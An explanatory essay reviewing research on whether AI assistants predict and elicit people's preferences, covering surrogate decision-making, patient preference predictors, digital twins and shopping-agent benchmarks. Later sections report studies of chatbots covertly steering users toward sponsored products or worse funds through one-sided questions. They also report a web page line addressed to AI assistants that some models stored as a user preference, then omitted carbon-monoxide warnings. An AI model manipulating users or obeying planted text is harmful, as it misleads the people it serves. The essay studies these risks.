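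*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models choose worse as the number of candidates grows, and that they favour options near the start of the list. Dividing the candidates into smaller groups and shuffling their order made the models considerably more reliable, but required more computation. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 AI shopping agents and found that the order of the products, their ratings, their prices and psychological nudges largely determined what the agents picked. An assistant that reads all four hundred listings may therefore still recommend a flat because it appeared early in the list. A tenant searching alone also favours early listings, but can notice that they stopped reading at page three.

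Searching through more options doesn't make up for a poor picture of what the person wants, either. Strange Loop Canon describes a theoretical paper by Annie Liang on finding a partner, in which meeting two people in person beats searching through infinitely many AI representations if personalities vary in enough ways. This is because the errors in the representations grow faster than the benefit of having more of them.

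Gains from search may also shrink as more people use assistants. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI agents will make searching and communicating easier but also cause congestion, and leaves the net effect on welfare an open question. Strange Loop Canon simulated a market where customers' agents contact tradespeople. When every customer had an agent, the tradespeople received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit to the market dropped by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. An experiment that gives an assistant to only one tenant in a city would miss this effect, because the other tenants would still be reading the listings themselves.

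## Do assistants predict a person's preferences better than other people can?

When people can't make a choice themselves, an assistant should be compared with whoever would otherwise choose for them, rather than with how well they would choose unaided. A tenant who starts a job abroad next week, for example, may have no time to look at flats and, without an assistant, would probably have a friend or sister choose one. For a patient in a coma, a relative or doctor decides.

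This makes the match rate a fairer measure than before, because a stand-in's job is to choose what the person would have chosen. The match rate still can't show that a stand-in chose better than the person would have.

A stand-in can predict a person's preferences well by knowing what most people want or by knowing how this person differs from most. A program with data on thousands of tenants should know more about what most tenants want, while the tenant's sister should know more about how this tenant differs, because she remembers how they complained about the last flat.

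### Jokes

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, a task in which people should have many advantages. In one of the studies, as Cass Sunstein described it in Valley News (2016), the researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Each person rated the same 12 jokes, then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The recommender also worked from four of the partner's ratings, but it had learned from 454 people's ratings of the same jokes. It predicted more accurately than the partners did.

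*It's No Joke*, which quotes a Forbes article on the published paper, reports on 75 pairs, including spouses and close friends. Although 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years, people correctly picked the jokes that others found funniest only 57% of the time, while the algorithm did so 61% of the time. Guessing would score 50% if the task was to pick the funnier of two jokes.

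The recommender had data on which jokes most people laugh at and which jokes tend to please the same people, whereas the partners had to guess both, so its advantage didn't necessarily come from having more information about each person than their spouse had. It would lose this advantage with a joke that nobody had rated yet. *Recommendation as Generalization* also cites a 2008 study by Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues in which even strangers could outperform automated recommenders for people with atypical profiles.

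People were reluctant to rely on the recommender, partly because they thought a human's way of recommending jokes was easier to understand. A tenant may likewise let their sister choose because they can imagine how she will think, but that is a poor reason to expect her to predict their preferences better. People in the lottery experiment also misjudged which of two agents would better predict their preferences.

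### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

Most research on people who decide for others concerns patients who can't speak for themselves. In most American states, clinicians turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. The usual estimate is that surrogates correctly predict the patient's choice 68% of the time. This figure comes from a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007).

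Patients in a coma can't say whether their surrogate got it right, so the studies used imaginary cases. One asked whether doctors should try to revive a patient whose heart stops after a major stroke, when the patient can't breathe without a machine and will probably never wake up. Patients said what they would want, and their surrogates separately predicted the answer. The score therefore measures how well relatives predict a healthy person's view of an imagined illness. Surrogates making real decisions are also under stress, so Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that 68% may be too high. However, even a perfect surrogate might not reach 100%, because patients may not give the same answer twice.

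Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would appoint, and several studies found doctors less accurate than either. Talking things over beforehand also made little difference. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on what older people know about their partners' end-of-life wishes, earlier discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

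Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule based on surveys of what most Americans want, which uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios seem to have been easier than the rest, which would explain the surrogates' higher score. Many scenarios gave no figures for the chance of recovery, so the researchers had to decide how to apply the rule to phrases such as "unlikely". Still, the surrogates' familiarity with the patient gave them no overall advantage over a very crude rule.

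Surrogates might know something personal about patients and still only tie with the rule in accuracy, if they recognise unusual patients, whom the rule gets wrong, but misjudge ordinary ones. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* has data on this from 200 pairs, who considered four choices that a stroke patient might face. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. The last column of the table shows the score of a stand-in who gave every patient the more popular answer.

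| Choice | Surrogates | Same answer for every patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive trial, or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The last column is a little generous, since a real stand-in would have to know in advance which answer was more popular. For the first choice that is easy to guess. In that scenario, 195 of the 200 patients and 195 of the 200 surrogates chose the drug, so pairs formed at random would have agreed 95.1% of the time. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the actual figure with this one:

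kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than between random pairs. For the adaptive trial, on which patients were more divided, kappa was −0.02. Knowing the individual patient gave surrogates almost no help in predicting these choices. The unfamiliarity of the choices may explain this better than a general weakness in surrogates, since few couples have ever discussed adaptive trials.

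### Predictors trained on people's answers

David Wendler, who had helped test the crude rule, and Annette Rid proposed a patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys to learn how preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex, then predict what an incapacitated patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and colleagues, presents the first one built with machine learning, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. According to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, they trained the program on what people over 50 would want if they had a cardiac arrest and compared its predictions with those of the participants' relatives. It did as well as the relatives or better, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

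The assistant is therefore a reasonable substitute for a relative on the question of resuscitation, but its score isn't evidence that it can distinguish one person's preferences from another's. If two thirds of participants had wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would have scored 67%.

Some language-model systems seem to predict preferences better than relatives do, though the studies usually didn't have relatives answer the same questions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted synthetic patients' treatment choices with 70.5% accuracy, which she calls comparable to surrogates' accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and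 an early prototype, which learns people's priorities by asking them about scenarios. We can't compare the 70.5% or the 86.7% with the usual 68% for surrogates, because scores depend on the question, and surrogates' scores ranged from 49% to 96% within the stroke study alone. Agreement can also rise because people come to share the system's view, as some of Fell's participants did with their energy agents.

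*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether seeing some of a person's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney helps a program predict the rest. Language models that saw 20 decisions predicted the others little or no better than those that saw none. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say that they were undecided. The 20 decisions therefore contained a good deal of information about the person that the language models failed to use. Fitted weights also predicted better than language models in the study of heart transplants.

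### The dispute over personalised predictors

Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor argued that even accurate predictions would fail to respect the patient if they came from other people's answers. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares using such predictions to sentencing an offender by the reoffending rate of their demographic group. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing to fine-tune (further train) a language model on the patient's own data, such as emails and earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be both more accurate and more respectful because they would reflect the patient's own values and reasons.

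In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin argues that language models are trained to predict the next piece of a text, and that success at this gives no reason to expect them to predict medical preferences well. Climate models are also built to predict, but he notes that nobody would use one to find out whether a patient wants dialysis. He adds that a model's answer can change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, so it is unclear which answer would count as the prediction.

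Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that models are sensitive to wording, but reply that people are too, and that developers can test prompts systematically or combine the answers to several. They also accept that no one can fully check a prediction about a patient who will never wake up, but say the same is true of a relative's prediction. They propose giving relatives and programs the same imaginary cases to see which predicts better, and they quote another commentator, Meier, who suggests building the programs to find out.

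Testing can settle the technical objection, but Sharadin also has a moral one. A system that developers reward only for accurate predictions can succeed by steering people toward preferences that are easier to predict. A video app that nudges its users' tastes does limited harm, but he considers it seriously wrong for software to shape what someone wants at the end of their life. This danger depends on when the system interacts with the patient. A predictor that uses only old emails, after the patient has lost consciousness, cannot influence them, but a "patient co-pilot" of the kind NUS Medicine is developing could, because it discusses scenarios with people while they are well.

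In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if a patient's messages and records reveal what they would want, relatives and doctors should read those directly, because a fine-tuned model strips away when the patient said something, to whom, and whether they were joking. Marchegiani adds that if the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer from patterns in other people's writing, and that answer will look just as personal.

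Marchegiani's main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and many of her messages agree. Lately she has told a close friend that she is having doubts, but she has hidden them from her family. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the view that appears most often. She would rather have software search Alice's records and quote the relevant statements for and against, each with its date and source, for relatives and doctors to weigh. Marchegiani concedes that this is worse for privacy, because a search for views on life support could also reveal an affair.

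The dilemma leaves out evidence spread over many choices. A tenant may never have written that they would pay £20 a month to save a minute's commute, but 50 of their past choices could reveal it. In the kidney study, nobody had stated their answer to the next case, yet 20 earlier decisions were enough to predict it fairly well. Marchegiani could reply that people's emails seldom contain 20 decisions about life support. That is probably true, and it suggests asking people to decide some cases while they are well, instead of searching their messages.

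Marchegiani's retriever also leaves relatives to combine the evidence, and both Dawes's work on experts and the 68% figure suggest that people are not very good at this. But relatives can question a quotation in a way they can't question a bare prediction. Earp and colleagues describe a predictor that supports its answer by citing an old email, in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. Marchegiani objects that there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular message. A system could search for the messages first and then predict from them, which would meet much of her objection.

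Some critics deny that accuracy is what matters. In an exchange with Earp and colleagues that Marchegiani recounts, Annoni argues that respecting someone's autonomy requires following a decision they actually made, such as an advance directive (written instructions for their future care), and that a correct guess about their inclinations doesn't qualify. Earp and colleagues answer that a prediction based on the patient's own words preserves some of their agency. Annoni's objection would seem to apply to a wife's correct guess too, so it isn't a reason to prefer relatives over programs.

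Surrogates often have aims other than choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates' control over how decisions are made should take priority even over the patient's preferences. Some feared that predictors might be used as an excuse for denying expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided by what was best for the patient, not by what the patient would have chosen, and a match rate counts such a decision as a mistake whenever the two differ.

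### What digital twins know about a person

Before they built their own predictor, Starke and Jox warned that a personalised language model might fall back on the majority view in its training data when the patient disagreed with that view. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that developers can fix. Studies of digital twins have since measured how serious the problem is, though they used surveys, not medical decisions.

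The largest public set of digital twins is Twin-2K-500, which Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. About 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions each, and a language model used some of each person's answers to predict other answers it hadn't seen. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% as accurate as people's own repeat answers to the same questions. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

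In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on topics from politics to luxury goods, and had their twins answer the same questions. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

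| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model with over 500 answers (the twin) | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of about 75% and a correlation of 0.20 can both be true because most people give similar answers to many questions. Suppose five people rate a policy 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A program that answers 5 for everyone is off by 0.4 points on average, out of a possible 6, so its accuracy is 93%. But its answers don't show who likes the policy more. With a correlation of 0.20, twins' predictions would correctly show which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, if answers follow a normal distribution.

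Comparing twins with people's own consistency doesn't solve this, because the average answer can also come close to that level. The same applies to an interview study by Park and colleagues, which Earp and colleagues cite as evidence that models can predict people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. The 85% is the models' match rate divided by the rate at which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, so the match rate itself was lower.

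Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how well language-model twins predict what is particular to each person, as opposed to what is true of people in general. They subtracted the average answer to each question and checked how well the model predicted each person's departure from that average. Across four datasets, it explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these departures. In all four, the average of the other participants' answers was a more accurate prediction than the language model's.

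Random changes in people's answers can't account for most of this failure. In Twin-2K-500, the same people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in how their answers differed from the average was stable. The model explained about 5%. Some of the stable part comes from people who give higher answers to everything, but nearly nine tenths of it is specific to the question. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

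An assistant that has to choose between options must get the question-specific part right. Suppose tenants on average rate flat A at 60 out of 100 and flat B at 70, and one tenant rates them 80 and 70. This tenant's ratings are 10 points higher than average overall. Adding 10 points to each flat's average gives 70 and 80, which still puts B ahead. The tenant prefers A because they rate A 10 points higher than this adjusted average and B 10 points lower. A twin that misses these differences will pick B, as it would for the average tenant.

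Giving the model more information about a person helped only a little. In data from Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better on the same data, though more capable ones have come out since. The subject of the questions mattered more, as the digital twins predicted a fair amount of the differences between people on ten questions about which policies they supported, but almost none on 29 questions about other things.

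Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning, but the two fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered less of the question-specific part than the same models without fine-tuning. One model's answers became almost as varied as real people's, but the differences didn't match those between the real people. These results don't directly test the medical proposal, which would fine-tune a separate model for each patient instead of one for everybody. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* also cites studies in which training on people's behaviour did improve predictions.

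A simple statistical model did better with the same records, explaining 9% of the variation in the 19 studies and 15% in Twin-2K-500, about two to three times as much as the language model. Its advantage over the twins was that it could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The joke recommender had the same advantage, which may be why it beat people's partners while the twins did poorly. An assistant that recommends films or flats can often get such data, but one deciding about a rare illness usually can't.

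None of the twin studies asked a friend or spouse to make the same predictions, so a twin with a correlation of 0.20 might still be a better guide to the person's preferences than their spouse. The surrogates in the stroke study did no better than the twins. But the person's own earlier answers were far more informative than the twin's, which favours collecting patients' answers while they can still give them. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. Someone who has never thought about life on a ventilator might accept the draft as written, and the directive would then record a preference that came from the predictor.

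## What happens when people do not yet know what they want?

Someone who has never thought about life on a ventilator has no earlier preference for a predictor to match. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if the person forms it while answering a question or comparing options. If a tenant's weight *w* is constructed, it has no value until the tenant works one out, and that value may depend on how the assistant asks.

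### One pair of bets, two rankings

The classic evidence is the preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people often chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. They later repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, gives a typical pair of bets from the casino, with chips worth 25 cents each:

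| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) | +9 chips |

People chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the long shot 88% of the time. Of the people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Random slips can't explain this, because they would produce reversals in both directions, and at most about one in nine of the people who chose the long shot could have priced the safer bet higher.

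These reversals can be expensive. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 15. They would pay 15 chips for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for 8. They would lose 7 chips without playing either bet, and an experimenter could repeat the same trades.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. In later work that fits this account, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of money.

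In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that subjects might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, ruled out bargaining tactics and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced 90% of reversals to the change of question and 10% to circular preferences.

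People's preferences also reverse in trade-offs like the tenant's. In one study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose the road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the more important feature more weight when they choose than when they fill in a number, perhaps because it gives them an easy reason for their choice.

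Suppose a tenant picks flat B (£1,500, 20 minutes) over flat A (£1,200, 50 minutes), which implies that *w* is above 10. The assistant then asks what rent would make B exactly as good as A, and the tenant says £1,420. That is £220 more than A to save 30 minutes, which implies that *w* is about 7.3 and that the tenant should take A. Both answers are honest, and more questions of either kind would only make the assistant more confident in one of the two figures.

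### Familiar choices

Slovic applies this view to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as homes, jobs and surgery. People already know what they want in some other choices, such as which coffee to buy when they have bought the same one for years. Much of the difference between people in the digital twin data was also stable over several weeks.

Practice can also remove preference reversals. According to Slovic, two teams of economists eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, also had people price bets individually. The results resembled those of an auction in the first round but differed by the fifth, so repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to remove reversals.

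Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice, so their early inconsistencies would be errors. However, people who lose money in a market when they contradict themselves may learn to settle on one answer, whether or not it reflects what they already wanted. In any case, tenants get little practice, because most choose a flat only once every few years.

### Features that need examples or explanations

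A question is no use to someone who has never heard of the feature it asks about. Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from information economics between three kinds of feature:

| Kind of feature | What the person needs before they can have a preference | Example for a tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Maximum rent |
| Experience | Examples to react to | An open-plan kitchen |
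| Credence | An explanation | A break clause in the lease |

In a test of the idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, the participant saw a question about one feature, such as the neckline or the material, and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that everyone handled the same way, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of things to explain.

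The study counted any preference a participant typed. It didn't test whether different examples would have led to a different preference, or whether participants would have ended up with a sweater they liked better. Someone who has just asked for examples may also feel obliged to give an answer.

CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this idea, has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target, the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly, but starts out aware of only a few of their own preferences. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items, and recommends five. The shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target.

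When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the shopper's full preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. With shoppers who had to form their preferences during the conversation, it succeeded 27.6% of the time. None of the five models passed 56% in any domain:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
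| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Part of the problem is that the agent starts with too little information. GPT-5.2 averaged only 57.0% even when shoppers could answer any question, and 27.7% when shoppers needed examples or explanations for some features.

The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but they didn't volunteer explanations, so shoppers never formed preferences about the features that needed explaining. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, typically used all five turns and had the best average success rate. That rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones from the catalogue. When they instead gave it the shopper's purchase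 history, its score fell in all three domains.

Shoppers with full preferences and complete descriptions also chose better than the agents, picking the target from the five recommendations more often than the agents had ranked it first. This favours having the assistant recommend options rather than decide, at least when it has explained them properly.

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated shoppers are simplified. A shopper needs only one suitable example or explanation to form a preference, and never revises or forgets it, so real people should be harder to help. The sorting of features is also artificial because it comes from purchase statistics, which put "waterproof" among the features that every clothes shopper needs to see examples of, and the author's name among those that every reader needs explained.

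More importantly, the target in CoShop determines every preference in advance. The shopper may not become aware of a preference, but can't form a different one. CoShop therefore tests only how well an assistant uncovers existing preferences. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who elicit values should instead work "as architects", helping to build a defensible preference, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one.

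### Preferences that change during the task

*AcCoRD* covers other ways preferences can develop, both in its simulated shop and in travel booking. Sometimes a user's wish is impossible, so the agent has to report the problem, such as a colour being out of stock, and find out what the user would accept instead. Other preferences are "triggered" by something the agent mentions. For example, a user might want running shoes with carbon-fibre plates only after learning that they exist.

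In the shop, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.80 out of 1 on ordinary preferences the user had left unstated, 0.82 on impossible ones (where it had to find the fallback) and only 0.23 on triggered ones. In travel booking, it scored 0.88, 0.61 and 0.65 respectively. Every model satisfied all of a user's preferences in fewer than 30% of tasks. Prompting the models to consider before each step whether they were unsure what the user wanted made little consistent difference.

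These scores may understate how well agents would do with real users. A simulated user reveals a triggered preference only if the agent mentions the exact detail the benchmark chose, such as a 19-serving tub of protein powder, while a real shopper might take an interest in many other details. Real users may also change their minds in ways the benchmark doesn't include.

### Steering through questions

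In these benchmarks, the designers write every preference a user can have, so an agent can't give users new ones. A real assistant that helps a tenant form a preference also chooses the questions, examples and explanations. It could steer the tenant towards a particular flat and then recommend that flat, and its match rate would still be high.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether an assistant can do this through its questions alone. In a simulation with no human participants, a language model asked a shopper one question about two products. A separate program then recommended one of them without access to information about which one was sponsored.

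In one example, headphones B are better on comfort, headphones A are better on another feature, and their battery life is equal. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. One shopper cares mostly about comfort, and another cares mostly about the feature on which A is better, which the question leaves out. Both truthfully answer "comfort", so both get B. A would have been much better for the second shopper, with a utility of 0.76 against 0.53 for B.

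When the model had neutral instructions, shoppers got the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases. The figure stayed at 40% when Li told the model that the platform would benefit from that product but that it should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's. The one-sided questions made 12 recommendations worse and none better. They misled a simple Bayesian program to a similar extent when it made the recommendations in place of a language model, so the problem lay in the questions.

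Li invented the shoppers' weights and built every case from one template of two products and three features. The test therefore shows that one-sided questions can mislead a fair recommender, but not how often shops ask such questions or how real shoppers would respond.

### Persuasion by shopping assistants

Li cites an experiment that tested a more direct kind of influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

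| How people looked for a book | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could be due to chance, so the labels may have had no effect. Only 22% of people in the third group and 15% in the last group reported noticing any bias. People chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly.

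To test whether people valued the book they had picked, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded participants were genuinely convinced. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost at least $2.99, which suggests that few cared much about their choice.

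When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuaded groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs the first time. It fell by one point in the search group. People may have changed their minds because they no longer wanted the book or because they resented the manipulation. If they had no favourite to begin with, neither offer can show whether the chatbot left them with a worse book.

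In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this problem by giving people a choice with a right answer. After deciding how much to invest, each person chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For the amount they had chosen, one fund paid more than the other whatever the index did.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
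|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a financial interest | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant with a commission | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. When the researchers asked the chatbot's model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so the chatbot could improve people's choices a great deal. But if sponsors were equally likely to promote either fund, only 61% of investors would choose the better one, slightly fewer than without advice. Telling investors about the bank's interest made no reliable difference.

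Investors could in principle have caught the chatbot's bad advice by working out the fees, but someone who is still forming a taste in books or flats has no such calculation to check advice against. In another experiment, described in ProMarket, people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

### When an assistant remembers a preference

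A preference the user stated can still do harm if the assistant applies it where the user never meant it to apply. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five language models 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety, along with a few remembered facts about the user. Each question had two or three points the user needed to know before deciding.

Every model left out more of these points when its memory included one added line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers. The share of answers missing at least one point rose from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Depending on the model, 78–96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

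The largest effect came from a preference the user had never expressed. Cahyono had the models summarise a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved the line as the user's wish for very short answers, and usually for answers without warnings too. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved it. Later, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and didn't mention carbon monoxide.

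With the planted preference in memory, Gemini and DeepSeek also made decisions that depended on the user's values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80% of these cases, and DeepSeek did so in 95%. Neither did so with neutral memory. A user who has no preference about insurance yet needs the trade-off explained.

Cahyono tested two ways to stop models from leaving out essential information when users seemed anxious and wanted simple answers. The first was to tell the models to keep essential information and to admit when they had left details out. They then disclosed most of the gaps, but much of the content was still missing. The second was to have the model list the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then write the short answer around them. This worked better in four of the five models.

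The study didn't show that the omissions lead people to worse decisions. When another language model played the user, the planted preference didn't increase the share of harmful or uninformed plans, perhaps because that model could supply the missing information itself. The five models were also inexpensive. Other models wrote and checked the questions, and a single non-expert reviewed them.

### What accuracy can mean

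Some preferences exist before the conversation starts. If a tenant can't pay more than £1,400, an assistant that records a limit of £1,600 has made a mistake. Researchers need another standard for judging how an assistant handles preferences that form during the conversation.

One possible target, which CoShop assumes, is what the person would want after seeing the relevant examples and explanations. This gives the assistant a reason to bring up the break clause. But someone has to decide which examples and explanations are relevant, and the person may still be as undecided as Joe in the cafeteria after seeing them all.

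Slovic suggests judging the process, writing that in decision analysis, "Truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." A researcher who doesn't know how much each feature matters to the user can still check whether the assistant asked about the features on which the options differ and described each option fairly. In Li's test, an AI judge found all 20 of the one-sided recommendations it examined consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly poor. When it checked whether the question had covered the main trade-off, it marked all 20 as failures. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argues that doctors who help patients form preferences should do so consciously and without dominating them.

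An assistant can also look for recommendations that don't depend on how it asked. The tenant's choice implied a *w* above 10, and their answer about rent implied 7.3. Suppose flat F costs £1,300 and is 30 minutes from work. It beats both A and B for any *w* between 5 and 20, so unless the tenant would pay more than £20 a minute, the assistant can recommend it without resolving the contradiction. If there is no such flat, the assistant can show the tenant both answers and ask them to reconsider, as Raiffa and Schlaifer did with business experts.

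Another test is whether people stand by their choice after learning how the assistant influenced it, as in Salvi and colleagues' second offer. This test can show that a preference depended on the influence being hidden, but people may also reject a good book because they are annoyed, or keep a poor one because they already have it.

Even if an assistant passes all these tests, two equally fair conversations could leave the same tenant with different weights, one set favouring flat A and the other flat B. A researcher would then have no grounds for calling either flat a mistake, or for crediting an assistant with an improvement because it recommended one flat rather than the other.

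## Does better elicitation widen the assistant's advantage?

If two fair conversations would leave a tenant with different weights, there is no fixed target to measure an advantage against. Suppose instead that the tenant has a settled weight and that we know it. Then

assistant's advantage = regret of the unaided choice − regret of the assistant's choice

Better elicitation usually lowers the assistant's regret. Since regret can't fall below zero, the assistant's advantage can't exceed the tenant's regret when choosing alone, so someone who already chooses well has little to gain from even a perfect assistant. But the questions can also help the tenant think, and if the tenant then chooses better alone, the advantage may shrink even though the assistant has improved.

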